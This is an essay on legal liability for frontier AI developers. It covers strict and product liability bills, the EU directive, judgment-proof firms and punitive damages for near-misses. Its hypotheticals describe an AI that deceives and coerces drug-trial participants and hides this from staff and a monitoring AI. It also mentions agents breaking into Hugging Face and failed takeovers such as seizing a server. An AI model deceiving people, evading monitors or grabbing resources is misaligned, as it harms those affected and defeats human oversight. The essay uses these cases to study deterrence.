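A legislature can itself classify an activity as abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a model bill published in July 2026 for states to adapt, does this for the development, training and release of frontier models, so no judge would have to weigh the six factors. The bill's findings follow the Restatement on grave risks that care cannot eliminate, but on common usage they state only that a few companies carry on the activity and profit from it.

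The Act's liability rules cover companies that have used more than about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a training run and that develop, maintain or control a frontier model. The figure is in brackets, so each state can choose its own. The model must handle at least two kinds of thinking task, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing a catastrophe. After a catastrophe, the victims should be able to show that the company and its model meet these conditions.

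Strict liability begins at 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or accumulate over twelve months across all of a developer's models. A popular chatbot that contributed to two or three deaths a week could therefore reach the threshold without any single disaster.

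Liability under the Act begins abruptly at its thresholds. If a developer's models kill 99 people in a year, the families get nothing under the Act and must rely on other law. At the hundredth death, the developer becomes strictly liable for all the deaths. This probably distorts decisions less than it seems to, because no company can aim for exactly 99. A more serious problem is that the Act does nothing about smaller accidents that reveal a large danger. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, and it would count only if a court found that it had significantly disrupted critical infrastructure.

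**Defences.** A developer could not argue that its model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design, which deals with loss of control. Misuse is less well covered. The main example of catastrophe in the institute's brief is a model helping someone with a bioweapon, but the Act has no clause stating that a developer remains liable when a terrorist commits the crime. The developer could therefore still argue that the crime was a superseding cause. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, warns that developers may act as if they will escape liability for such crimes, whether or not they would. Adding one sentence to the Act could close this gap.

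**Joint liability.** Every frontier developer in the model's "chain of development" is liable for the whole loss, and those that pay can recover from the rest according to how much each contributed. The chain includes the maker of any base model that another company used to create its own, whether by further training or by distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Suppose a foreign company distils an American model, the copy causes $2 billion of covered harm, and a court puts the American company's contribution at 10 per cent. Victims could collect the full $2 billion from the American company, which would then have to pursue the foreign one for $1.8 billion. The American company would argue that its contribution was too remote and, presumably, that it never agreed to the copying.

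The Act makes a company that releases a model's weights strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of them, or from any model derived from them. This applies even when strangers modify the model. In other respects the clause is milder than the general rule, which has no five-year limit and does not expressly require that the harm be foreseeable. The Act does not make clear whether the general rule still applies to an open model after five years. A state adopting the bill would also need to fix this clause's reference to a "high-capability AI model", a term the Act never defines.

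**Exemptions.** Businesses that use, host, resell or build on a model are exempt, as are end users, suppliers of data or tools, and universities. The businesses and suppliers must be independent of the developer, so a developer cannot avoid liability by selling through a subsidiary it manages. All of them remain liable under other law, so a hospital that let an agent change prescriptions unsupervised could still face a negligence suit.

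**Indemnities.** An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs or liability. The Act would void any contract that makes an outside business indemnify a frontier developer, and would override contract terms that send victims to arbitration or limit their claims. Dickinson Wright describes a provider whose contract makes customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The provider could not use that clause to pass on a judgment under the Act. This is a drawback when the customer could have prevented the harm most cheaply. If a water company ignored its supplier's warnings and connected an AI agent to its pumps, the developer would pay and could not recover the money through an indemnity. The developer could still refuse to supply such customers.

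The Act doesn't require developers to carry insurance or hold any minimum amount of money. Its findings mention harm that no victim could absorb or insure against, yet a developer with $300 million could lawfully release a model and end up owing billions in damages.

### AI as a defective product

The other route is product liability, which already applies to cars and ladders and does not require proof of carelessness. At the September hearing on rogue agents, Hawley argued that AI companies should face the same standards as every other manufacturer (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, 2026). Plaintiffs are trying this route in misuse cases too. In St. Clair v. X.AI, a woman alleges that a chatbot turned photographs of her into sexually explicit images at users' request. She has sued only the developer and has not identified the users (Barnes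 & Thornburg, *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*, 2026).

Strict product liability is less strict than its name suggests, because the plaintiff must prove a defect. American law recognises three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked wheel. A design defect affects every unit, and in many states the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. A failure to warn depends on what the maker knew or should have known. Only liability for manufacturing defects does not depend at all on how careful the maker was. For design defects, the plaintiff must again name an available precaution, so the third and fourth groups of customers in the example above would still cost the developer nothing.

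AI complicates the distinction between design defects and manufacturing defects. Every copy of a model is identical, which suggests that its defects are design defects. But nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to break into Hugging Face, so a plaintiff could argue that the agents departed from their intended design and therefore had a manufacturing defect. If a court accepted this, developers would be liable for harm from loss of control even if they had taken all possible care.

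Durbin and Hawley's *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would make that argument harder because it defines a system's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors". A victim could sue over a careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defective condition that makes the system unreasonably dangerous. For a defective design, the victim must normally prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable", which Leake & Andersson point out the bill does not define. The bill attaches this burden to the claim for careless design. It is less clear whether the burden also applies to the strict claim, where a developer can be liable despite taking all possible care, and this could decide how strict the bill is in practice.

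The bill handles misuse better than most. A system can be defective if it is unreasonably dangerous when "misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner", and a developer escapes strict liability only if someone else's substantial modification was the sole cause of the harm. The bill covers financial and reputational injury, which ordinary negligence often excludes. It applies to nearly any software that makes predictions or recommendations, not only to frontier models.

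But the bill lets individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general sue, so a company such as Hugging Face may not be able to. The bill also judges defects at the time of "sale or distribution". Dickinson Wright reports that the Hugging Face attack was driven mainly by a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and OpenAI would say that it had neither sold nor distributed that model. The ARCH Act avoids this problem by referring to development and training.

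The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a companion to the ARCH Act, makes frontier models products under state law, with no catastrophe threshold. It keeps the state's tests for defects and adds factors for the court to consider, such as whether a person could realistically have stopped the system in time, how well safeguards resist circumvention, whether the weights were secure, and how independent the testing was. Developers would have to keep records for at least six years, and a court could infer that missing records were unfavorable to the developer. This partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from looking for risks, since a company that skipped a test would have a gap in its records. A developer that blames someone else's alteration would have to prove that the alteration was substantial and caused the harm. Changes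 that the developer should have known a release would enable, such as removing the safety training from open weights, would not count.

New Jersey legislators have gone furthest. Under Assembly Bill A5607, which a committee approved on 19 October 2026, a company that offers a chatbot would be liable whenever the chatbot injured one of its users, however careful the company had been. According to the National Law Review, the bill does not make clear whether the user would have to prove a defect. The provision would protect only users, not third parties, and it could apply to a shop with a customer service bot.

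Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) focuses on agents and the people they injure. Her announcement of 7 October 2026, carried by Targeted News Service, describes it as a way to hold developers accountable for harm their agents cause. It would most obviously help an outsider whose accounts an agent emptied. The act is a discussion draft, which a member of Congress circulates for comment before introducing a bill, so its terms may change. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, also a discussion draft, contains provisions very close to the AI LEAD Act's, including the exception for manifestly unreasonable designs (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026)).

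### The European directive

The European Union has already chosen product liability for AI. Its revised Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and the developer as its manufacturer. The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must take into account the product's ability to keep learning after release. This addresses the UIC Law Library's concern that a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful later.

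The directive helps victims most through its rules on evidence. A court can order a company to disclose the evidence it holds, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume the defect or the causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or the link is likely. A manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party's act also contributed to the damage, so if criminals exploit a defect in a chatbot, its developer is still fully liable to the victims.

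The directive still has large gaps. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face would get nothing. Individuals can claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work at all. A developer also escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may withdraw this defence in some circumstances. The defence weakens strict liability's main advantage over negligence, which is the incentive to look for dangers that nobody yet understands.

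### Centrepiece or gap-filler

Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that tort law has an important but secondary role. As Weil describes their position, tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators set meaningful rules. They worry that courts adapt too slowly, that a reckless company may ignore the prospect of a lawsuit, and that strict liability might hinder innovation. Weil replied in his article describing tort law as the centrepiece.

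The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Weil accepts that judge-made law may be too slow and wants legislatures to set the liability rules early, because companies change their behaviour when they expect to pay for harm. For companies that underestimate the risk, he would add compulsory insurance. He reports that the other three accept his point about strict liability and new safety research. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who can judge the risks better, and when. A regulator must decide in advance how safe is safe enough, whereas a court decides after a particular system has failed. Weil argues that strict liability is also easier for courts than negligence, since they don't have to work out what reasonable care would have meant in a highly technical field. That is true of the abnormally dangerous route but not of a design-defect claim, where experts would argue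 at length about alternative designs.

Events since 2024 have favoured Weil on one practical point. Tort law is supposed to fill the gap only until Congress passes binding rules, but the gap remains very large. Krishnan reports that the White House still prefers voluntary commitments, which Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed at the hearing as unenforceable.

The objection about innovation is that AI benefits people who never pay for it, so a company that pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit will do too little. Suppose, in the customer example, that each group also produces $2 million of benefits for outsiders, perhaps through faster medical research. Admitting the third group now yields a net gain of $1 million, while admitting the fourth still yields a net loss of $1 million. The company admits two groups under strict liability and four under negligence. Society gains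 $17 million in either case, but would gain $18 million with three groups.

Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits. A payment of $2 million a group would lead the developer to serve exactly three groups of customers. He notes that Congress already spends billions on such subsidies, and he thinks regulation would slow innovation at least as much as strict liability for the same reduction in risk. The weakness of his proposal is that somebody in government has to identify and price the benefits, and he doubts regulators can make that kind of judgment about risks. Durbin and Hawley answer, in a one-page summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, that their bill doesn't stop companies from innovating. That is true, but it doesn't address the third group of customers.

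Over-deterrence is a bigger danger where the same people receive the benefit and the harm. Suppose a medical chatbot saves 100 users who would otherwise have died, and its bad advice kills 10 who would otherwise have lived. At $10 million a life, the developer would owe $100 million under strict liability without a defect test, with no offset for the $1 billion of good. Subscription fees might recover some of that value, but probably not much. The developer's easiest response is to make the chatbot refuse medical questions, and then 100 people die instead of 10. A jury applying a defect test could weigh the lives saved.

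This objection applies to the New Jersey bill if courts there read it as not requiring a defect. It also applies to the ARCH Act, because deaths among users count towards the Act's threshold of a hundred. The objection is much weaker when the victims are outsiders, such as people killed by a pathogen, because they got nothing in exchange for the risk. There is a good case for combining strict liability towards outsiders with a defect test for users. Trahan's draft comes closest in aim to the rule for outsiders, since Wu reports that its purpose is to help third parties sue.

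Critics of liability for open models argue that developers would stop releasing them, ending the outside research and independence from a few suppliers that open models make possible. The ARCH Act's compute threshold and university exemption spare most small projects, and a large company can test how its model behaves with its safeguards removed. The European directive is more lenient, excluding free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside any commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

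A better reason for caution is that users could switch to open models from developers whom American courts can't easily reach. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would bar foreign developers from deploying systems in the United States unless they appoint an agent there to receive lawsuits. That requirement might work against a company selling a service, but it would do little to stop people from using model weights that anybody can download.

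Weil thinks the most important of the three authors' objections is perhaps that tort law cannot deal adequately with very large harms. In the example, strict liability stopped the developer at two groups because the developer could pay the $4 million of damage for each. If the damage were $400 billion, no company could pay it, and the developer would have much less reason to stop.

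## Harms larger than anyone can pay

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay what it owes to the people it injured. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) uses the term for anyone who cannot pay a judgment in full, including those who can pay part of it. In that sense, even the richest company in the world is judgment-proof against a large enough disaster.

Shavell's simplest example is a person with $30,000 who might cause an accident costing $100,000. He can't lose more than he has, so he treats the accident as if it cost $30,000. A power company with $100 million faces the same limit when it considers a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. It may build the plant when it shouldn't and spend too little on running it safely.

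### A precaution that the developer does not buy

Suppose a frontier developer has $100 billion in assets and no insurance. Its model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The developer could halve that chance by spending $300 million a year, perhaps on monitoring its agents much more closely. Strict liability applies, and the courts work perfectly.

| | The public | The developer |
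|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $1 trillion | $100 billion |
| Expected yearly loss without the precaution | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Expected yearly loss with the precaution | $500 million | $50 million |
| Yearly saving from the precaution | $500 million | $50 million |
| Saving minus the $300 million cost | $200 million | −$250 million |

The precaution's benefit to the public exceeds its cost, but its benefit to the developer does not, so the developer doesn't take it. The developer would find it worthwhile only if it had at least $600 billion to lose.

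The same limit affects the decision to run the model at all. If the model earns $400 million a year and has no other benefit, the developer will keep running it, because its own expected loss is only $100 million. But the public loses $1 billion a year on average, so the model should be switched off.

Shavell found that the shortfall in care is less severe under negligence. Under strict liability, the precaution only makes it less likely that the developer will have to pay. Under negligence, a developer that has taken every reasonable precaution owes nothing, so the precaution saves it the whole $100 million. That is still too little to make the precaution worth buying here, but a developer with $300 billion would buy it under negligence, whereas under strict liability it would need $600 billion. This counts against strict liability when the possible harm far exceeds what a company can pay.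 However, the advantage of negligence depends on the court recognising the precaution and finding out whether the developer took it, and it does not help when the model should not be running at all.

MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, qualifies Shavell's comparison of the two rules, because Shavell assumes that care costs effort and not money. A company that spends money on care has less left for victims to take, so in effect the victims pay for part of the care. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that this discount matters little when an accident is unlikely. In the example it is worth about $150,000 a year, which is nothing beside a $300 million bill. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though he states that it did not fund the research.)

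The developer also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. An insurer that could cover the whole $1 trillion would have to charge at least $1 billion a year, and $900 million of that would pay for losses the developer would never have borne.

### Three ways for a loss to go uncollected

**Losses above the firm's assets.** The developer in the example cannot pay $900 billion of the harm, but others might be able to pay some of it. One of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to parties that have money and some control over the company, such as its parent. Otherwise a company can put its most dangerous work in a small subsidiary. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found in 1990 that small firms had multiplied in hazardous industries as liability for long-term harm grew, which is consistent with companies doing this.

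Another remedy is to let only companies with a minimum amount of assets do the work. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) warns that this can undesirably exclude some companies. In the example, a developer would need $1 trillion in assets to cover the catastrophe. This requirement would probably exclude every developer whose model did $5 billion of good a year, even though the model's expected harm is only $1 billion.

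**Losses above what insurers can cover.** Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of private insurance by combining several policies. He puts the surplus of all American property and casualty insurers, roughly their assets minus their debts, at about $1.1 trillion. Insurers need that money to back the policies they have already sold on houses, cars and factories, so they could not commit all of it to one AI company.

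A damages award requires a living plaintiff, a working court and money that still has value. A collapse of government could remove the court and the money's value, and human extinction would remove all three. Neither the developer nor its insurer would then pay anything, even if the developer had unlimited wealth.

If the developer in the example had $20 billion of insurance that paid once its own assets ran out, the bill would divide as follows.

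| Harm | Developer pays | Insurer pays | Nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $115 billion | $100 billion | $15 billion | $0 |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $20 billion | $880 billion |
| Courts no longer function | $0 | $0 | All of it |

Weil uses the term "uninsurable risk" for the risk of harm that no damages award could cover. Most of the harm in the $1 trillion catastrophe falls into this category, as does all the harm from a disaster that ends the courts. The most insurance the private market can offer would pay for 2 per cent of the $1 trillion.

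### How large the losses and the companies are

A trillion dollars is a reasonable figure for the harm from a catastrophe, since 100,000 deaths at $10 million a life would reach it. In October 2020, before any vaccine had been authorised in the United States, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers forecast that COVID-19 would cost the country about $16 trillion, roughly half of it in lost output and the rest in lives cut short and health damaged. A pandemic that somebody started with a model's help could plausibly do harm on that scale. Industrial accidents are usually far smaller. BP survived the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, whose cost it put at about $65 billion.

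The claims developers already face are closer in size to BP's bill. Specialist insurers quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, say the largest AI companies are building up potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers sell cover for such claims, so they have some interest in a high estimate. The estimate also reflects many separate disputes over matters such as copyright and chatbot advice as AI spreads through the economy, rather than a single disaster. According to the report, the biggest developers could pay many of these claims, but one major incident could overwhelm them.

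Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. It hopes to raise more than $100 billion at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams urging Congress to delay the sale, which cites the New York Times. The sale would raise about as much as the developer in the example has in total.

### Character Technologies runs out of money

A company can become judgment-proof without any catastrophe. Investors valued Character Technologies, the defendant in the Garcia case, at $1 billion in 2023 (Los Angeles Times, *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets*, 2026). When it filed for bankruptcy, it estimated both its assets and its debts at between $50 million and $100 million (NDTV Profit, *How A $1 Billion 'Emotional AI' Startup Collapsed in Just Three Years*).

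In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), Character.AI blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Its monthly losses would probably have led to financial trouble even without lawsuits.

The families are still in a poor position. When the company filed for bankruptcy, the five settlements agreed in principle in January were neither final nor paid, according to *Character.AI ist insolvent*, a German F-NEWS article relaying Reuters. The bids for the app and the Disney licence include $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the lowest estimate of the company's debts. The company expects to complete the sales around the end of December if a judge approves them (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). If its monthly losses continued,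 it would lose about $20 million during the bankruptcy by then. F-NEWS points out that the bankruptcy does not automatically end claims against other defendants such as Google, which has plenty of money.

Much of Character AI's value was gone before its creditors could claim it. Google hired the two founders as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal (PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026)). Disney later hired 66 of the 86 employees and is expected to pay them $180 million over three years, nine times the $20 million it offered the company for the licence, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, a Swedish report citing Reuters. Representatives of 41 states objected that the hiring had put other bidders at a disadvantage. The judge let the sale process continue but did not approve the releases from legal claims that Disney and the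 former employees had negotiated.

This can happen without anyone acting improperly. Employees are free to leave a failing company, and creditors have no claim on their future wages. Much of an AI company's value lies in the knowledge of its staff, which creditors cannot seize as they could a factory. Trout notes that California, where many of them work, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

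### Can a trillion-dollar company pay?

Character Technologies was small, but the leading developers are much larger. Trout found in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and thought it extremely unlikely that a $20 billion liability would exhaust any of them. He expected a liability of that size to bankrupt several start-ups and was unsure about OpenAI. To his surprise, he concluded that being judgment-proof was not the industry's main problem.

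His figures date from mid-2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. A valuation near $2 trillion strengthens his conclusion, at least for that company. But he chose $20 billion because insurers could cover about that much, and a company that can survive a $20 billion judgment may not survive one for $1 trillion.

Victims also cannot collect a company's valuation, which is what investors would pay for a share of its future profits. Investors would pay much less after a catastrophe. The company could try to sell new shares, but if it owed more than it was worth, the new investors' money would go to the victims, so few people would invest.

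Other creditors would also want to be paid. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable. Suppose the developer in the example went bankrupt owing its suppliers $400 billion on such contracts, and the suppliers ranked equally with the victims. The victims would then receive about $71 billion of the $100 billion. The suppliers' claim would be smaller if they could sell the computing capacity to someone else.

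The reply is much stronger as an argument about deterrence, though. The owners of a company worth $2 trillion lose $2 trillion if it is wiped out, however much the victims recover. Such a developer would take the full $1 trillion loss into account and would buy the $300 million precaution. So the example applies to a developer whose owners have about $100 billion at stake, and the owners of some leading developers today have far more.

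The owners' incentive is still limited by what their company is worth. Suppose a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19 would cost $16 trillion and has the same 1-in-1,000 chance each year. Halving that chance would be worth $8 billion a year to the public but only $1 billion to the owners of a $2 trillion company, so they would refuse a precaution costing $3 billion a year. A company's value can also fall quickly. Character Technologies went from a value of $1 billion to bids of a little over $52 million in about three years, and most of Anthropic's $2 trillion value rests on profits it has yet to earn.

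### Survival and reputation

Another reply is that no company wants to destroy itself, whatever the courts do. Trout takes this seriously and describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who point out that the owners of a bankrupt firm lose its future profits as well as its current assets. A firm that mainly fears being ruined by an accident may therefore take more care than is efficient.

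But a company can fail only once, so its owners lose the same amount whether the accident that ruins it kills 10,000 people or 10 million. The owners' wish for the company to survive explains why they count its whole value as at stake, but it does not raise their stake above that value.

In Evans and Gilpatric's model, a firm that wants to survive can also become less careful if it is more likely to fail commercially than through an accident. Suppose the developer in the example has a 5 per cent chance of losing out to its rivals each year, and the cost and delay of the precaution raise that to 5.1 per cent. The precaution lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points but raises the chance of commercial failure by 0.1 points, so a developer that cared only about its own survival would refuse it. Large fixed commitments, such as Anthropic's computing contracts, probably also discourage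 precautions, because they make any loss of revenue more dangerous to the firm.

Reputation is a good incentive to fix frequent, visible faults. Trout notes that a company that stopped its chatbot from making things up would win customers, so it has good reason to try even without liability. But customers can't observe whether a developer has cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and would rarely pay more for it. A disaster would also damage competitors' reputations, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged the reputation of the whole American nuclear industry, so the developer that caused it would bear only part of the damage. And if the developer expected the government to rescue it because the economy had come to depend on it, it would fear a disaster even less.

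Trout cites news reports from 2024 and 2025 of leading developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, or finishing them only after release. The reports fit his argument that competition crowds out work on rare disasters, though they don't show how much care the companies would have taken with more money at stake.

He also imagines OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI having to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. His gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Musk would not behave much differently, since the industry's leaders describe the race in existential terms. If he is right, damages might not influence them much either. But $80 billion is a small part of what the leading companies are now worth, and directors and lenders, who also have some influence, may care more about money than the founders do.

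The people who run these companies seem aware of the danger. Anthropic's draft prospectus reportedly tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders who read that warning can decide whether to buy, and limited liability means they can lose only what they invest, but the public has no such choice. In the example, the $880 billion that nobody would pay afterwards can influence the developer only if somebody charges for it in advance, while the company still exists and a court can still make it pay.

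## Charging for a catastrophe when a near-miss occurs

No court can collect $1 trillion from a developer that has $100 billion, but it might collect a smaller sum earlier if the developer first has an accident that everyone can recover from. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts add punitive damages when a plaintiff wins a suit over harm that the developer can pay for and that is linked to an uninsurable risk the developer was running. These damages would charge the developer for the larger risk while it still has the money.

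The proposal is still current. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk by Weil on it in February. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a revised version of the article is due to appear in 2027 as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*.

### A drug trial that goes wrong

Weil imagines an AI system that a company has put in charge of a clinical trial for a risky new drug. Honest recruitment goes badly, so the system deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from the staff and from a second AI meant to monitor it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million.

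The jury also finds that putting the system to work carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

The system deceived people to finish one drug trial, when it might have waited and deceived them to do something much worse. Perhaps its goals were narrow, or it cared only about the near future. But the people who deployed it presumably thought it was honest, so they can't have been sure it would fail in such a limited way. Weil told AXRP that if they could show good grounds for being sure of that, then perhaps they had not risked anything very bad. He also counts failed takeovers as near-misses, such as a system that scams people online to build up resources and seizes control of a server before someone shuts it down.

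Courts would need a threshold above which risk counts as uninsurable. Weil said in the same interview that he understood the largest insurance policies to be about $10 billion, although his paper used a threshold of $1 trillion. He would have courts start with a low threshold and raise it if the developer proves that it can insure more. A developer with a $100 billion policy would face ordinary damages for harm up to that amount, and only the risk of larger harm would count towards punitive damages.

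### Damages for harm that escapes liability

Economists had already defended punitive damages on similar grounds. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argued that courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, whoever caused the harm had a significant chance of escaping liability for it.

Suppose a factory secretly dumps chemicals. Each dump does $1 million of damage, and the victims trace one dump in four to the factory. If the factory pays $1 million for each traced dump, it pays an average of $250,000 per dump. If it pays $4 million, the average equals the harm. So the court should divide the harm by the chance of liability, which here gives $1 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. The total doesn't depend on how wicked or rich the factory's owners are, although American courts consider both.

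The factory escapes liability when nobody discovers its dumping. A frontier developer would escape it because the damages are too large to collect, or because no court is left to collect them. Weil applies the same reasoning to both, since compensation alone gives either company too little reason to be careful. But the factory's undetected dumps happened, while the developer would be paying for a catastrophe that hasn't happened and probably never will. That difference doesn't matter to a company deciding whether to release a model, which cares about what it expects to pay. It may well matter to judges, who would also have to drop their requirement of malice or recklessness.

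### The formula

Weil gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- **N** is the expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct: the chance of each catastrophe times the harm it would do, added together.
- **CP** is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- **CT** is all the payable harm expected from the same conduct.
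- **EP** is an elasticity, which measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2.
- **EA** is the average elasticity across all the payable harms.

The first fraction divides N among the plaintiffs according to how much each lost. The second moves money towards the plaintiffs whose injuries are most closely linked to the large risk.

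Suppose the drug trial injured two groups, each with $10 million of harm. The system deceived the first group into joining. It gave the second group the wrong appointment dates, so they missed doses. The cheapest way to halve the deception might be to train and monitor the system for honesty, which would cut the uninsurable risk by 45 per cent, so the elasticity is 0.9. The cheapest way to halve the scheduling errors might be a calendar check, which would cut the uninsurable risk by 5 per cent, so the elasticity is 0.1. The average is 0.5. If N is $2 billion, the first group receives $1.8 billion under the formula and the second receives $200 million.

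The weighting matters because a developer will look for the cheapest way to prevent the injury that triggers an award. If a scheduling error triggered the full $2 billion, the developer would add a very good check for scheduling errors, and the system would be about as dangerous as before.

However, the formula uses only the ratio of the two elasticities. If they were 0.09 and 0.01, the awards would be the same, even though neither precaution would do much about the catastrophe. Weil states a stricter condition in an online discussion of the proposal, making punitive damages available only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small harm also tend to reduce the large risk. A developer whose small accidents have little to do with its large risks would pay the full N under the formula, but much less under the stricter condition.

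### Estimating the risk

N is the hardest number to estimate. Weil suggests using model evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. For each route to catastrophe, testers would use one set of tests to estimate the chance that the model is capable of taking it, and another to estimate the chance that a capable model would do so. If they put these chances at 10 per cent and 1 per cent for an attack on the power grid that would cost $1 trillion, that route would add $1 billion to N. The total for all the routes is a lower bound, since the testers will have missed some. Weil would also have them consider general signs of danger, such as a tendency to deceive people, seek power or resist being shut down.

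N is the estimate that a reasonable person would have made when the developer trained or deployed the system, using the information the developer had or should have had. So in Weil's scheme the testers may use an accident to decide which routes to examine, but may not raise their probabilities because of it. On AXRP he was a little more flexible, saying that the way a system failed can show something about what its developer should have known, as long as the jury doesn't read too much into it. That is reasonable in principle, but a jury that has just heard how an AI deceived 100 patients will probably find it hard to consider only what the company knew or should have known a year earlier.

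The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a more mechanical rule called "foom liability," after a nickname for an AI that improves itself explosively. A court would go through a checklist of features that might let an AI kill everyone, and punitive damages would grow exponentially with the number that applied. Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil replied that they would still have plenty of discretion, since a system may be only partly self-improving, and that weighting every item equally is arbitrary. He would welcome a simpler formula than his own if its inputs were easier to estimate, and he pointed out that a legislature could require juries to use it.

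His broader defence is that anyone who wants to reduce AI risk has to estimate it, and regulators have to do so before any system has failed.

### How large the award has to be

The developer in the earlier example has $100 billion, no insurance, and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. It would refuse a $300 million precaution that halves the chance, because the precaution saves it only $50 million a year. Of the $1 trillion, $900 billion is uncollectable, which comes to an expected $900 million a year. This is N for the developer. (In the drug trial, Weil counts the whole $1 trillion. Doing that here would charge the developer twice for the $100 billion it would lose anyway.)

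Suppose it also has a 1-in-100 chance each year of a near-miss, and the precaution halves that chance too. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, the court divides $900 million by 1/100 and awards $90 billion.

| Developer's expected yearly cost | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Its own loss in a catastrophe | $100 million | $50 million |
| Near-miss awards | $900 million | $450 million |
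| The precaution | $0 | $300 million |
| Total | $1 billion | $800 million |

The precaution now saves the developer $500 million a year, the same as it saves the public, so the developer buys it.

Weil's formula gives the same answer if CT is the payable harm the developer could have *expected* beforehand. If a near-miss does $10 million of damage and has a 1-in-100 chance, the expected damage is $100,000. The victims' losses are 100 times that, so their award is 100 times N, or $90 billion. But Weil also suggests measuring CT by the harm the system actually did, which makes the victims' share 1 and their award only $900 million. The developer would then expect to pay $9 million a year for a risk that costs the public $900 million. The drug trial award has the same problem, because $2 billion is the right charge only if an accident of that kind was almost certain to happen. Only the expected-harm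 version works, but it requires the jury to estimate another probability.

The rarer near-misses are, the larger each award has to be, and if they are rare enough, the award exceeds the developer's assets. The next table assumes that the precaution always halves the chance of a near-miss.

| Yearly chance of a near-miss | Award needed | Award the developer can pay | Yearly saving from the precaution |
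|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $9 billion | $9 billion | $500 million |
| 1 in 100 | $90 billion | $90 billion | $500 million |
| 1 in 200 | $180 billion | $100 billion | $300 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $900 billion | $100 billion | $100 million |

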